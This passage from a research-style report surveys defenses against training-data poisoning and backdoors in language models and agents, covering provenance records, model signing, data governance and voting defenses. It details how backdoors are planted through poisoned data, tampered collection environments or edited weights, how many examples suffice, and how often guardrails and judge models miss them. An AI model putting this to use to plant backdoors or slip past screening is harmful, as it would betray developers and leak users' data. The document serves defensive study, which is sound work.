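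Atlas would detect a cloud provider that swapped in a different dataset, but only if the hardware and the log's operator are trustworthy. The prototype's attestation also ran on CPUs, while developers train large models mainly on GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues list weak support for GPU attestation as a limitation. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs offer isolated computing, which may help address this limitation.

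Another obstacle is the time hashing takes. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking files every time someone loads them, because an insider could tamper with them in storage. But hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Their system, Sentry, computes the hashes on the GPU, where the data has to go anyway. Sentry was up to 269 times faster than CPU hashing for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. The largest gain was for a hash function that CPUs handle slowly. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the speedup on the main test GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times.

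For datasets, Sentry must also handle shuffling, because a training batch may mix examples from many suppliers in random order. It computes a digest for each example and adds it to a running sum for that supplier, which comes out the same in any order. It then compares the final sum with the one the supplier signed. On a text dataset loaded in batches of 32, this check took 5% of the data-loading time, compared with 76% for the CPU version. However, the sum is complete only after the model has trained on every example once, so if the check fails, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

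Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose replacing trust in hardware with mathematics. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The process has four steps:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash of the starting model, the training settings and a Merkle root of the dataset. Each leaf of the tree covers an example and its labels for source, licence and processing.
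2. For each training step, the trainer produces a proof that the examples came from this dataset and that the update followed the published settings.
3. The trainer combines these proofs into a single one.
4. The verifier checks the combined proof against the published values.

The method is practical only for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, although several machines could share the work. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proofs require approximate arithmetic, which made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%. The proof correctly failed when the researchers secretly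 changed the training settings. A false source label would not make it fail, because the proof shows only that the label hasn't changed since the trainer published the root.

Proving a full training run still takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training iteration of a fairly small image model. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves one evaluation of the finished model, and it handles models about a hundred times larger than earlier systems did. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proofs of this general kind certify that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. This is useful for checking that a contractor delivered a working model, but it doesn't show which data the contractor used. A backdoored model could pass if none of the auditor's inputs contained the trigger.

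### What developers sign today

Developers now have standard tools for signing finished models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software writes a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash for each (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), and then signs it. A user can check the files against the manifest and the signature against the publisher's claimed identity. These checks would reveal the altered chat template described earlier if the attacker changed the file after the publisher signed the model.

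Some large publishers and model hubs have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

Coverage is still far from complete. Hugging Face, the largest of these hubs, hosts more than two million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of a model's origin or training data. Cisco's toolkit is designed to make up for missing records by comparing two models' weights for signs of a common ancestor. It could show that a supposedly original model is a modified copy of another, which would matter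 if the other model turned out to have a backdoor.

Records for training data are worse. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) says that developers assemble training sets from dozens or hundreds of sources and that the licence information is often missing, wrong or impossible to verify. The paper is about licensing, not security, but a developer who can't establish a document's licence may not know much about its author either.

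### Does provenance stop both attacks?

The case for provenance as a defense against both poisoning and backdoors rests on four premises:

1. The record covers everything in the training data.
2. The sources it names are honest.
3. No outsider has infiltrated those sources.
4. The training run used the recorded data and nothing else.

If all four are true, an attacker could not have poisoned the training data, so the model has neither always-on poisoning nor a backdoor from poisoned data.

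The main advantage of provenance against backdoors is that none of these premises involves a trigger. Checking a document's origin is no harder when the trigger is rare or unusual, and the developer doesn't have to guess the payload. But the argument depends on its premises, and each of them can fail.

**Completeness.** Even a small gap in the record can leave room for a backdoor. If a developer can trace 99.99% of a billion documents, 100,000 remain untraced, which is 400 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their simplest backdoor. An incomplete record probably protects better against always-on poisoning than against backdoors, because the poisoned share of the data seems to matter more there than the number of documents. If the untraced documents are average in length, they make up 0.01% of the tokens, a tenth of the share that Graf and colleagues used to bias their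 models.

Zhang and colleagues studied website owners who deliberately served faulty code to AI crawlers. A record of one of their pages could be completely accurate, with a correct address, a matching hash and a genuine signature from the owner. The same is true of a record of fine-tuning examples that a contractor poisoned before signing them. Provenance helps in these cases only if the developer already has a reason to distrust the source, or later uses the record to find out who supplied a bad example.

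A provenance record is an especially weak guide to whether web data can be trusted, because it usually identifies a site and not the person who wrote each sentence on it. If a pretraining set includes a page with a stranger's comment on it, the record will correctly name the host site, which may be reputable. If a domain expires and someone else buys it, the address stays the same. A hash of the page from before the sale would reveal any change to its content, but a developer who first collects the page afterwards has nothing to compare it with.

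Auditors can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes, but this does not work well for models. *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion piece in Business Today, points out that two identical training runs produce different weights, so mismatched hashes prove nothing. It also argues that a backdoored checkpoint can have a valid chain of attestations, because attestation moves the user's trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to reduce the need for this trust, but researchers have so far tested them mostly on small models and adapters.

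The record of a training run also has to include the starting weights. Even if a trainer proves that it fine-tuned a model on clean data, the model could still have a backdoor from pretraining, like the one in Hu and colleagues' models, or one that an attacker wrote directly into the base model's weights. To rule these out, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs records of how the original developer trained it, which a signature on the downloaded weights does not provide.

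## Rules for who and what may change the training data

A provenance record protects a model only if somebody acts on it, which doesn't always happen, as the download scripts that ignored published hashes show. Data governance makes such checks mandatory. It sets rules for who may add or change training data, what they must check first, who must approve the change and who must act if the data turns out to be bad.

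To enforce rules about suppliers, a developer needs records of who supplied which data. But records don't make up for missing rules. For example, a log may correctly show that a contractor's account added 4,000 examples when nobody had decided whether that account should be able to add any.

### What each control blocks

To poison a training set, an attacker has to get data accepted, get it into the files the training run reads, and keep it there until training starts. To benefit, the attacker also needs people to keep using the resulting model. Each of these controls interferes with at least one of those steps.

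| Control | What it requires | Attack step it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | Data and checkpoints may come only from approved suppliers, sites and tools | Offering poison from an unknown source |
| Least-privilege write access | Each person or program can change only what its job requires | Altering the training set through any stolen account |
| Two-person review | A second person must approve every change | Adding poison as a lone insider |
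| Quarantine | New data waits in separate storage while staff examine it | Reaching a training run before anyone has looked |
| Versioning and rollback | Every change creates a new version, and old versions remain available | Changing data unnoticed, or keeping poison in later runs |
| Bill of materials | Each model has a list of its datasets, base model and their versions | Keeping affected models in use because nobody knows which they are |
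| Supplier certificate | The supplier signs an assurance that its data contains no known poison | Passing poison through a careless supplier |
| Incident plan | Named people can stop training, withdraw a model and warn its users | Exploiting a fault after someone has discovered it |

Write access and approval rules apply to every change, whatever it contains, so they protect against both always-on poisoning and backdoors. Quarantine and incident plans are less effective against backdoors with rare triggers because they depend on somebody noticing a fault, and people are likely to notice such a backdoor only after other developers have built on the model.

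In ordinary software, a bill of materials lists a program's components. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends a machine learning version called an ML-BOM in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. If a developer learns that version 3 of a dataset contains poison, ML-BOMs show which models were trained on it, but they don't prevent the attack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that bills of materials, signatures and similar records improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

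Rollback is also harder for models than for ordinary software, because restoring an earlier dataset does not change a model that has already been trained. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, points out that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the model. The developer therefore has to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the poisoned data and retrain from there, which takes little compute for a small fine-tuning run but a great deal if the poison entered early in pretraining.

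### One dataset from offer to use

Suppose an online shop wants to fine-tune an agent to handle customer requests. A supplier offers 4,100 recorded conversations in which an agent looks up orders and changes addresses, but has poisoned 100 of them. These numbers come from an experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, where adding 100 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked 97% of the time.

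The shop's admission rules require a supplier to be a registered company with a named contact and other customers. This supplier meets those rules, though an anonymous account on a dataset hub would not. It also signs a certificate that the data contains no known poison. This is false, but the shop cannot yet find that out. The certificate will give the shop a contractual claim later, which may deter a supplier with a reputation or assets to lose.

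The files arrive with a valid signature and go into quarantine. The account that receives them can write nowhere else, so the supplier can't touch the shop's other data. Two employees then read a random sample. A sample of about 120 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned one, so the reviewers will probably see the poison, but they may not recognise it. In a poisoned conversation, the agent reads a customer record that contains an ordinary-looking privacy notice, then calls a tool that sends the record to an outside address. A reviewer who knows that the shop's agent should never do this will object, but if both reviewers take it for routine compliance logging, they will approve it.

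Under a stricter rule, the shop would list every tool and outside address in the data and reject any it hasn't approved. That would catch this payload, but *Malice in Agentland* notes that an attacker facing network restrictions could choose another action, such as deleting data, changing permissions or sending an email through an approved connection.

Suppose the reviewers approve the data. A trial model completes customers' requests as well as before, and the dataset receives a version number, an entry in the bill of materials and a place in the next training run. The supplier has passed every check under its real name. If a customer later reports a leak, the shop can find and withdraw the affected models and identify the supplier. The controls therefore work much better after a leak is discovered than before. They would be no better at preventing the leak if an attacker had deceived an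 honest supplier.

### Three entry points for poisoned agents

The revised version of *Malice in Agentland* compares three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent: supplying poisoned fine-tuning data, tampering with the environment in which a developer records an agent's actions, and publishing a checkpoint that already contains the backdoor. In each case, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to an attacker's server. The experiments used simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark and web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

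With direct poisoning, the attack's success on customer-service tasks rose sharply past a threshold. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced the payload in about 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%. On web tasks, 225 poisoned examples out of about 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave 99% success. If a threshold like this held more widely, a developer could limit how many examples it takes from any one supplier. An attacker could get around the limit by posing as several suppliers, and the right limit would differ between tasks.

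The second entry point is a particular problem for governance because the developer collects the data itself, by recording a strong "teacher" model to train a smaller one. If the teacher obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a website or tool, the recording shows an agent leaking data. The web pipeline had two checks in which other models assigned a goal to each recording and judged its quality. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up among about 54,000. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed the same hidden instructions in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. After fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and about 92%.

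A provenance record would correctly describe these recordings as the developer's own work, so admission rules have to cover the sites and tools an agent may use during collection, as well as the datasets the developer buys.

To test the third entry point, the researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples, and in all web tasks. These were severe cases, since 50% of the original customer-service training data and 25% of the original web training data were poisoned. A backdoor planted with less poisoned data might not last as well.

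The researchers also tested several safeguards. They screened the training data with four guardrail models, which classify content as safe or unsafe. Two of these, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, caught less than 1% of the poisoned examples in every test. The table shows results for the other two, along with a method that looks for unusual internal activity and two general-purpose models that judged the agent's actions.

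| Entry point | Safeguard | Web tasks: detection / false positive rate | Customer service: detection / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning data | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% |
| Collection environment | AprielGuard | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Collection environment | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |
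| Downloaded checkpoint | Watch the Weights | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| Downloaded checkpoint | GPT-5 nano as judge | 89.1% / 0.0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| Downloaded checkpoint | GPT-5 mini as judge | 100% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 89.2% |

AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate is the best result for data screening, but it would still miss about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples, more than the 225 that had an effect in the direct attack. Watch the Weights flagged almost everything because the researchers had to calibrate it on data that differed from the real tasks. The judges did well on web tasks, where an agent rarely has a reason to contact an outside server, and badly in customer service, where handling personal data is normal. The full GPT-5 model caught only 29% of the malicious web actions, fewer than either of its two smaller versions. These judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

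All of these safeguards examine content or behaviour. The experiments show how much may get past automated checks. They did not include an approved list of sites, a second reviewer or a limit on each supplier, so they do not show how much such governance rules would stop.

### Checkpoints from other developers

Microsoft's security researchers returned to the third entry point in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote that report, tested this kind of attack by backdooring two open models and running them in three coding tools. The payloads stole data, damaged files or disrupted the user's work, and the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

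Some of the backdoored models also scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a company that admits whichever checkpoint performs best could choose the attacker's. Syros and colleagues write that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. An honest supplier can therefore certify only that it knows of no backdoor.

*Malice in Agentland* experimented only with fine-tuning on examples, but suggested that later reinforcement learning would probably not remove a backdoor if the training rewarded only completed tasks. Syros and colleagues' backdoors did survive reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. However, the attacker ran that training and could tune it to preserve the backdoor, so a developer's own training might still remove it.

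Rules for training data can't stop an attacker who changes a model's weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes such an attack, called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten of a model's neurons (its basic computing units) and needs no training. The attacker must be able to modify the stored weights, which could happen through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Least-privilege access and two-person review therefore need to cover saved model weights too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

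Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a large amount. The comparison is probably less useful against a backdoor like Syros and colleagues', which is added by fine-tuning and may change as many weights as ordinary fine-tuning does. Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents audit the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs for these audits.

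In case a backdoor gets through, Microsoft also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits reduce the damage whether or not the payload has a trigger, but they do little against biased or false text. Microsoft is also tightening admission to Foundry, its platform for AI models. According to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the planned measures include checking where models come from and admitting only trusted publishers.

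### Advice and binding duties

Most published guidance on poisoned training data is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is a law. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published the main US document, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. An appendix to *Data Provenance*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, covers similar material. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, defines the attacks and surveys ways to reduce them without imposing requirements.

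| Document | Force | Main audience | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* (NSA and partners) | Advice | Organisations that use AI in their operations | Provenance tracking, digital signatures, encryption, secure storage |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Advice | Developers, researchers and standards writers | Shared definitions and a survey of mitigations |
| LLM04:2025 (OWASP) | Advice | Builders of language model applications | Vetting suppliers, ML-BOMs, dataset versioning, sandboxing, adversarial testing |
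| *Data Provenance* (RAND) | Advice | Organisations securing AI systems | Trust scores for sources, hashes, signatures, ML-BOMs |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding once it applies | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Documented practices for collecting and preparing data, including its origin |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding once it applies | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning |

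The joint guidance contains ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It covers three risks: poisoned data, weaknesses in the data supply chain, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system encounters. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) lists tasks for the firm's clients based on the guidance, such as updating incident plans and auditing existing AI projects.

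OWASP's list comes closest to the controls described above, but OWASP doesn't rank the measures or estimate how much each one helps. One of them, letting a model retrieve documents to reduce false answers, also gives attackers another set of documents to tamper with. RAND suggests scoring sources partly by citation counts and institutional affiliation. These scores would help exclude unknown publishers, but probably not strangers who comment on respected sites.

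Article 10 of the AI Act mostly concerns the quality of training data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer could meet much of this requirement without considering a deliberate attack. Article 15 names data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components, but lets the provider choose the measures. Neither article explicitly requires two-person review, a quarantine period or a bill of materials.

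Neither is in force for high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, a company that wants enforceable duties from its data suppliers can write them into its contracts. The articles cover only high-risk systems, so a developer that only publishes a general-purpose model falls under other parts of the Act.

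### Evidence that governance reduces attacks

No controlled study appears to have measured how much governance reduces successful poisoning. *Malice in Agentland* and the Microsoft research measure attacks and technical safeguards instead. A study of governance could hire attackers to submit poisoned datasets to teams with and without a given rule, then compare how many of the resulting models had a working backdoor.

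The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where developers must also decide whose files to trust. In June 2026, attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to release malicious versions of 32 packages from a Red Hat collection. The packages carried supply-chain integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. A rule that accepted any signed package from a known publisher would have accepted them.

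A second incident partly supports quarantine. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. The registry's administrators removed the first after about 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to the Romanian report *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri*. Based on normal download rates, people may have installed them about 150 times. Anyone who waited a day before accepting new versions would have avoided both. But waiting helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime, and anyone checking a dataset is unlikely to find a backdoor within a day.

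An incident plan has to cover more than rollback. In the same incident, the malicious code stole passwords and access keys, so returning to a clean version was not enough. Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their systems and replace every key the code could have reached, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. After a poisoning incident, a model's developer would similarly have to deal with whatever the model had already leaked or written, and with any later model trained on its outputs.

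Figures on adoption are also indirect. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, which give agents access to tools through a common interface. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the company could identify a source owner for 70% of the MCP servers and 93% of packages on npm, a large registry for JavaScript code. Of the malicious servers, 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox Security saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. Customers would have the same problem with a dataset that its supplier poisoned before the first release.

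## Checking sources and models against one another

Governance rules mostly cover who supplied a dataset and how it was handled, so poisoned data from a supplier with good paperwork can still get through. Cross-source verification checks the content by requiring independent sources or models to agree.

The sources have to be independent for this to work. Suppose a developer accepts a fact only if at least three of five sources state it, and each source has a 10% chance of containing the same error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three sources contain it is

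10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 1%. If four of the sources copied the fifth, the chance is still 10%, and the developer has gained nothing by consulting five. The recipe sites that copied one misprinted cooking temperature are an example. An attacker can also manufacture agreement, for instance by posting the same text in comments on many unrelated sites. Different names and addresses are therefore not enough. The sources have to be separate enough that one attacker can't corrupt most of them.

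### Checking claims against reference works

Medical claims are well suited to fact-checking because experts already maintain databases of medical facts. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency site AHRQ PSNet, describes a simulated attack that Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, says the models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified training data, according to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre.

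The trade report *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* recommends checking models' answers against biomedical knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program can extract the medical claims from an answer and look for matching links. The graph is an independent source if its curators don't fill it from the web pages the model learned from.

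This check runs on every answer, so it can catch a false medical claim whether or not a trigger produced it, and nobody has to find the trigger in advance. But it covers only payloads that are factual claims about the graph's subject. It would not catch a command that downloads a script, or a preference for Citroen over Renault, since honest sources also disagree about which is better.

Checking the training data in the same way is harder, especially for backdoors. A document that recommends the wrong dose contradicts other documents, but one that links a trigger to a payload may contradict nothing, because no honest source has a reason to discuss the link. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison stated such a link as fact. Rejecting every claim that no second source confirms would exclude such a document, but it would also exclude every true fact that appears only once, and an attacker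 could get around the rule by publishing the claim in several places. Poison that demonstrates a behaviour in sample conversations contains no claim to check.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Models can also be checked against one another without an outside source of truth. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into separate parts, trained a model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. They designed the method for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

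A hash of each training example determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move the others. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fixed the order of the examples and the random choices. An inserted example then changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

Suppose there are 50 parts and the models vote 32 to 18 for the correct label. In the worst case, each poisoned document moves one vote from the correct label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes.

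| Poisoned documents inserted | Worst possible vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 18 |
| 6 | 26 to 24 |
| 7 | 25 to 25 |
| 8 | 24 to 26 |

The result survives six documents for certain, and a seventh if the rule for ties favours the original winner. In general, the number of insertions that a result survives is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is ⌊14/2⌋ = 7 or ⌊13/2⌋ = 6. Altering an existing document counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two parts, so the same vote survives only three alterations.

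This guarantee, called a certificate, holds against any attack of that size, even if the attacker knows the defense. It also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not work on models trained without poison. Under that condition, only the models that received poisoned examples can respond to the trigger, and the others outvote them. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

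Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger certificate but leaves each model with less to learn from, and harder tasks require more examples.

Later researchers have improved the method but not removed this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by training several models on each example in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defense can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their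 data.

### Voting with language models

Fifty parts are far too few to certify a result against the 250 documents inserted in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A developer would need at least 500 parts, even if every model agreed. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens. Split 500 ways, that leaves 520 million tokens per part, which would suit a model of only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters. The developer would also have to run 500 models to produce each answer.

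The certificate probably understates the protection against real attacks, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough. If each of 50 models took 250 documents to corrupt, an attacker would need about 6,500 to corrupt 26 of them, and would have to craft the documents so that the hash assigned them to the right parts of the data. Splitting the data could make an attack much harder even where the certificate is small, although the small models might be easier to corrupt.

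Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models. A language model's output has no fixed list of labels, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early change can affect everything that follows. To address this, they have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They distinguish two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change the output at all, while validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to certify, because many changes of wording are harmless.

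In the paper's largest experiment, the researchers divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among 150 tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned an adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on each part and combined the resulting models into an ensemble. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a chosen wrong tool. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel could remove most of the delay. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the guaranteed minimum for the median request to 163 poisoned examples.

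Ghitu and Wicker also tested an actual attack that poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to promote a subject such as Tesla. With 20 parts, the certificate can't cover more than about ten poisoned examples, so it gave no guarantee here. Voting still reduced the attack's success in every case, from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst one. One likely reason is that a vote suppresses any behaviour that most of the models don't show at the same moment.

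However, all 500 adapters in the tool experiment used the same base model. If that model had a backdoor from pretraining, every model in the vote could share it and output the payload. The guarantee therefore covers only poison in the post-training data.

### Comparing retrieved passages

Voting is much cheaper for retrieved documents, because it requires no training. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defense called RobustRAG that queries the same model separately about each passage. One version works as follows:

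1. The system retrieves ten passages and asks the model to answer the question from each passage alone, or to say that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. If all ten passages produced an answer, the threshold in the short-answer tests was two.
4. The model writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages.

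If one passage states that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, "Fuji" gets one vote, and the program drops it unless another passage also leads the model to mention it. Another version combines the model's next-token probabilities across passages, which preserves more information in long answers.

When one passage in ten was malicious, Xiang and colleagues' defense guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, whatever that passage contained. These are lower bounds, and in one short-answer test with a 38% guarantee, the system answered 72% of questions correctly under the attacks the researchers tried. Across the tests, those attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defense. The defense made answers take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were malicious,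 because the useful passages could no longer outnumber them.

Reducing answers to keywords loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage, but uses another model to test every pair of answers for contradiction. It then keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked search results. Search ranking adds a partly independent check, since an attacker has to manipulate the search engine as well as the language model.

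The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter model that was given ten passages. In the attacks, one passage contained instructions meant to control the model's answer.

| Task | Defense | No attack | Attack in top-ranked passage | Attack in lowest-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, accuracy | None | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
| Factual questions, accuracy | RobustRAG | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
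| Factual questions, accuracy | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Writing biographies, score out of 100 | None | 72.6 | 65.1 | 18.5 |
| Writing biographies, score out of 100 | RobustRAG | 56.0 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Writing biographies, score out of 100 | ReliabilityRAG | 73.0 | 71.0 | 72.1 |

ReliabilityRAG preserved far more quality in the long answers. Its main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that malicious answers usually contradict honest ones. An attacker who adds a false detail that no other passage mentions would violate the second assumption.

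*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines information from several small samples of the retrieved passages. Its default test includes only one poisoned passage among eight. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who plant several documents that agree with one another and resemble honest ones. It runs the question through a separate model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how each passage shifts the model's internal activity. It subtracts the average shift, which mainly reflects the shared topic, then finds a central point that a minority of passages can't move far and discards the passages far from it.

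Quan and colleagues report low attack success even against attackers who knew how the filter worked. But those attackers had no access to the separate model. Since that can be any openly available model, a real attacker might guess which one it is and practise on it. The proof also assumes that poisoned passages are in the minority and separate clearly from honest ones. On an obscure subject, an attacker may have written most of the relevant pages, in which case comparing them will not help.

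These defenses are designed for tampered documents rather than faults in the model, but they could also block some backdoors. If a trigger is in one of ten retrieved passages, querying the model on each passage separately confines the payload to one answer, and the vote removes it. If the trigger is in the user's question, it accompanies every passage and can corrupt all ten answers.

### Comparing a model with a reference model

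To catch a fault in the model itself, a developer can compare its output with another model's. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, do this for each token as the model writes. If x_t is the next token, P is the probability that the suspect model gives it and P_ref is the probability from a second, reference model, the suspicion score is

s_t = P(x_t) / P_ref(x_t).

When the score reaches 20, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. For example, if a trigger makes the suspect model give a malicious web address a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces it. Like the knowledge graph check, CleanGen runs while the model is in use, so defenders don't have to find the trigger first, though they need access to both models' token probabilities.

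Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. It reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 0–3%, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. On ordinary requests, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens and barely changed answer quality.

Later tests gave mixed results, partly because of how the score works. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can reach 20, and CleanGen can flag a token, only if the reference model gives that token a probability of 5% or less. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports 0% attack success with a trusted reference model trained for the same task. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) also reports 0% when the payload was a fixed, unrelated text, but about 70% when it was an ordinary-looking wrong label.

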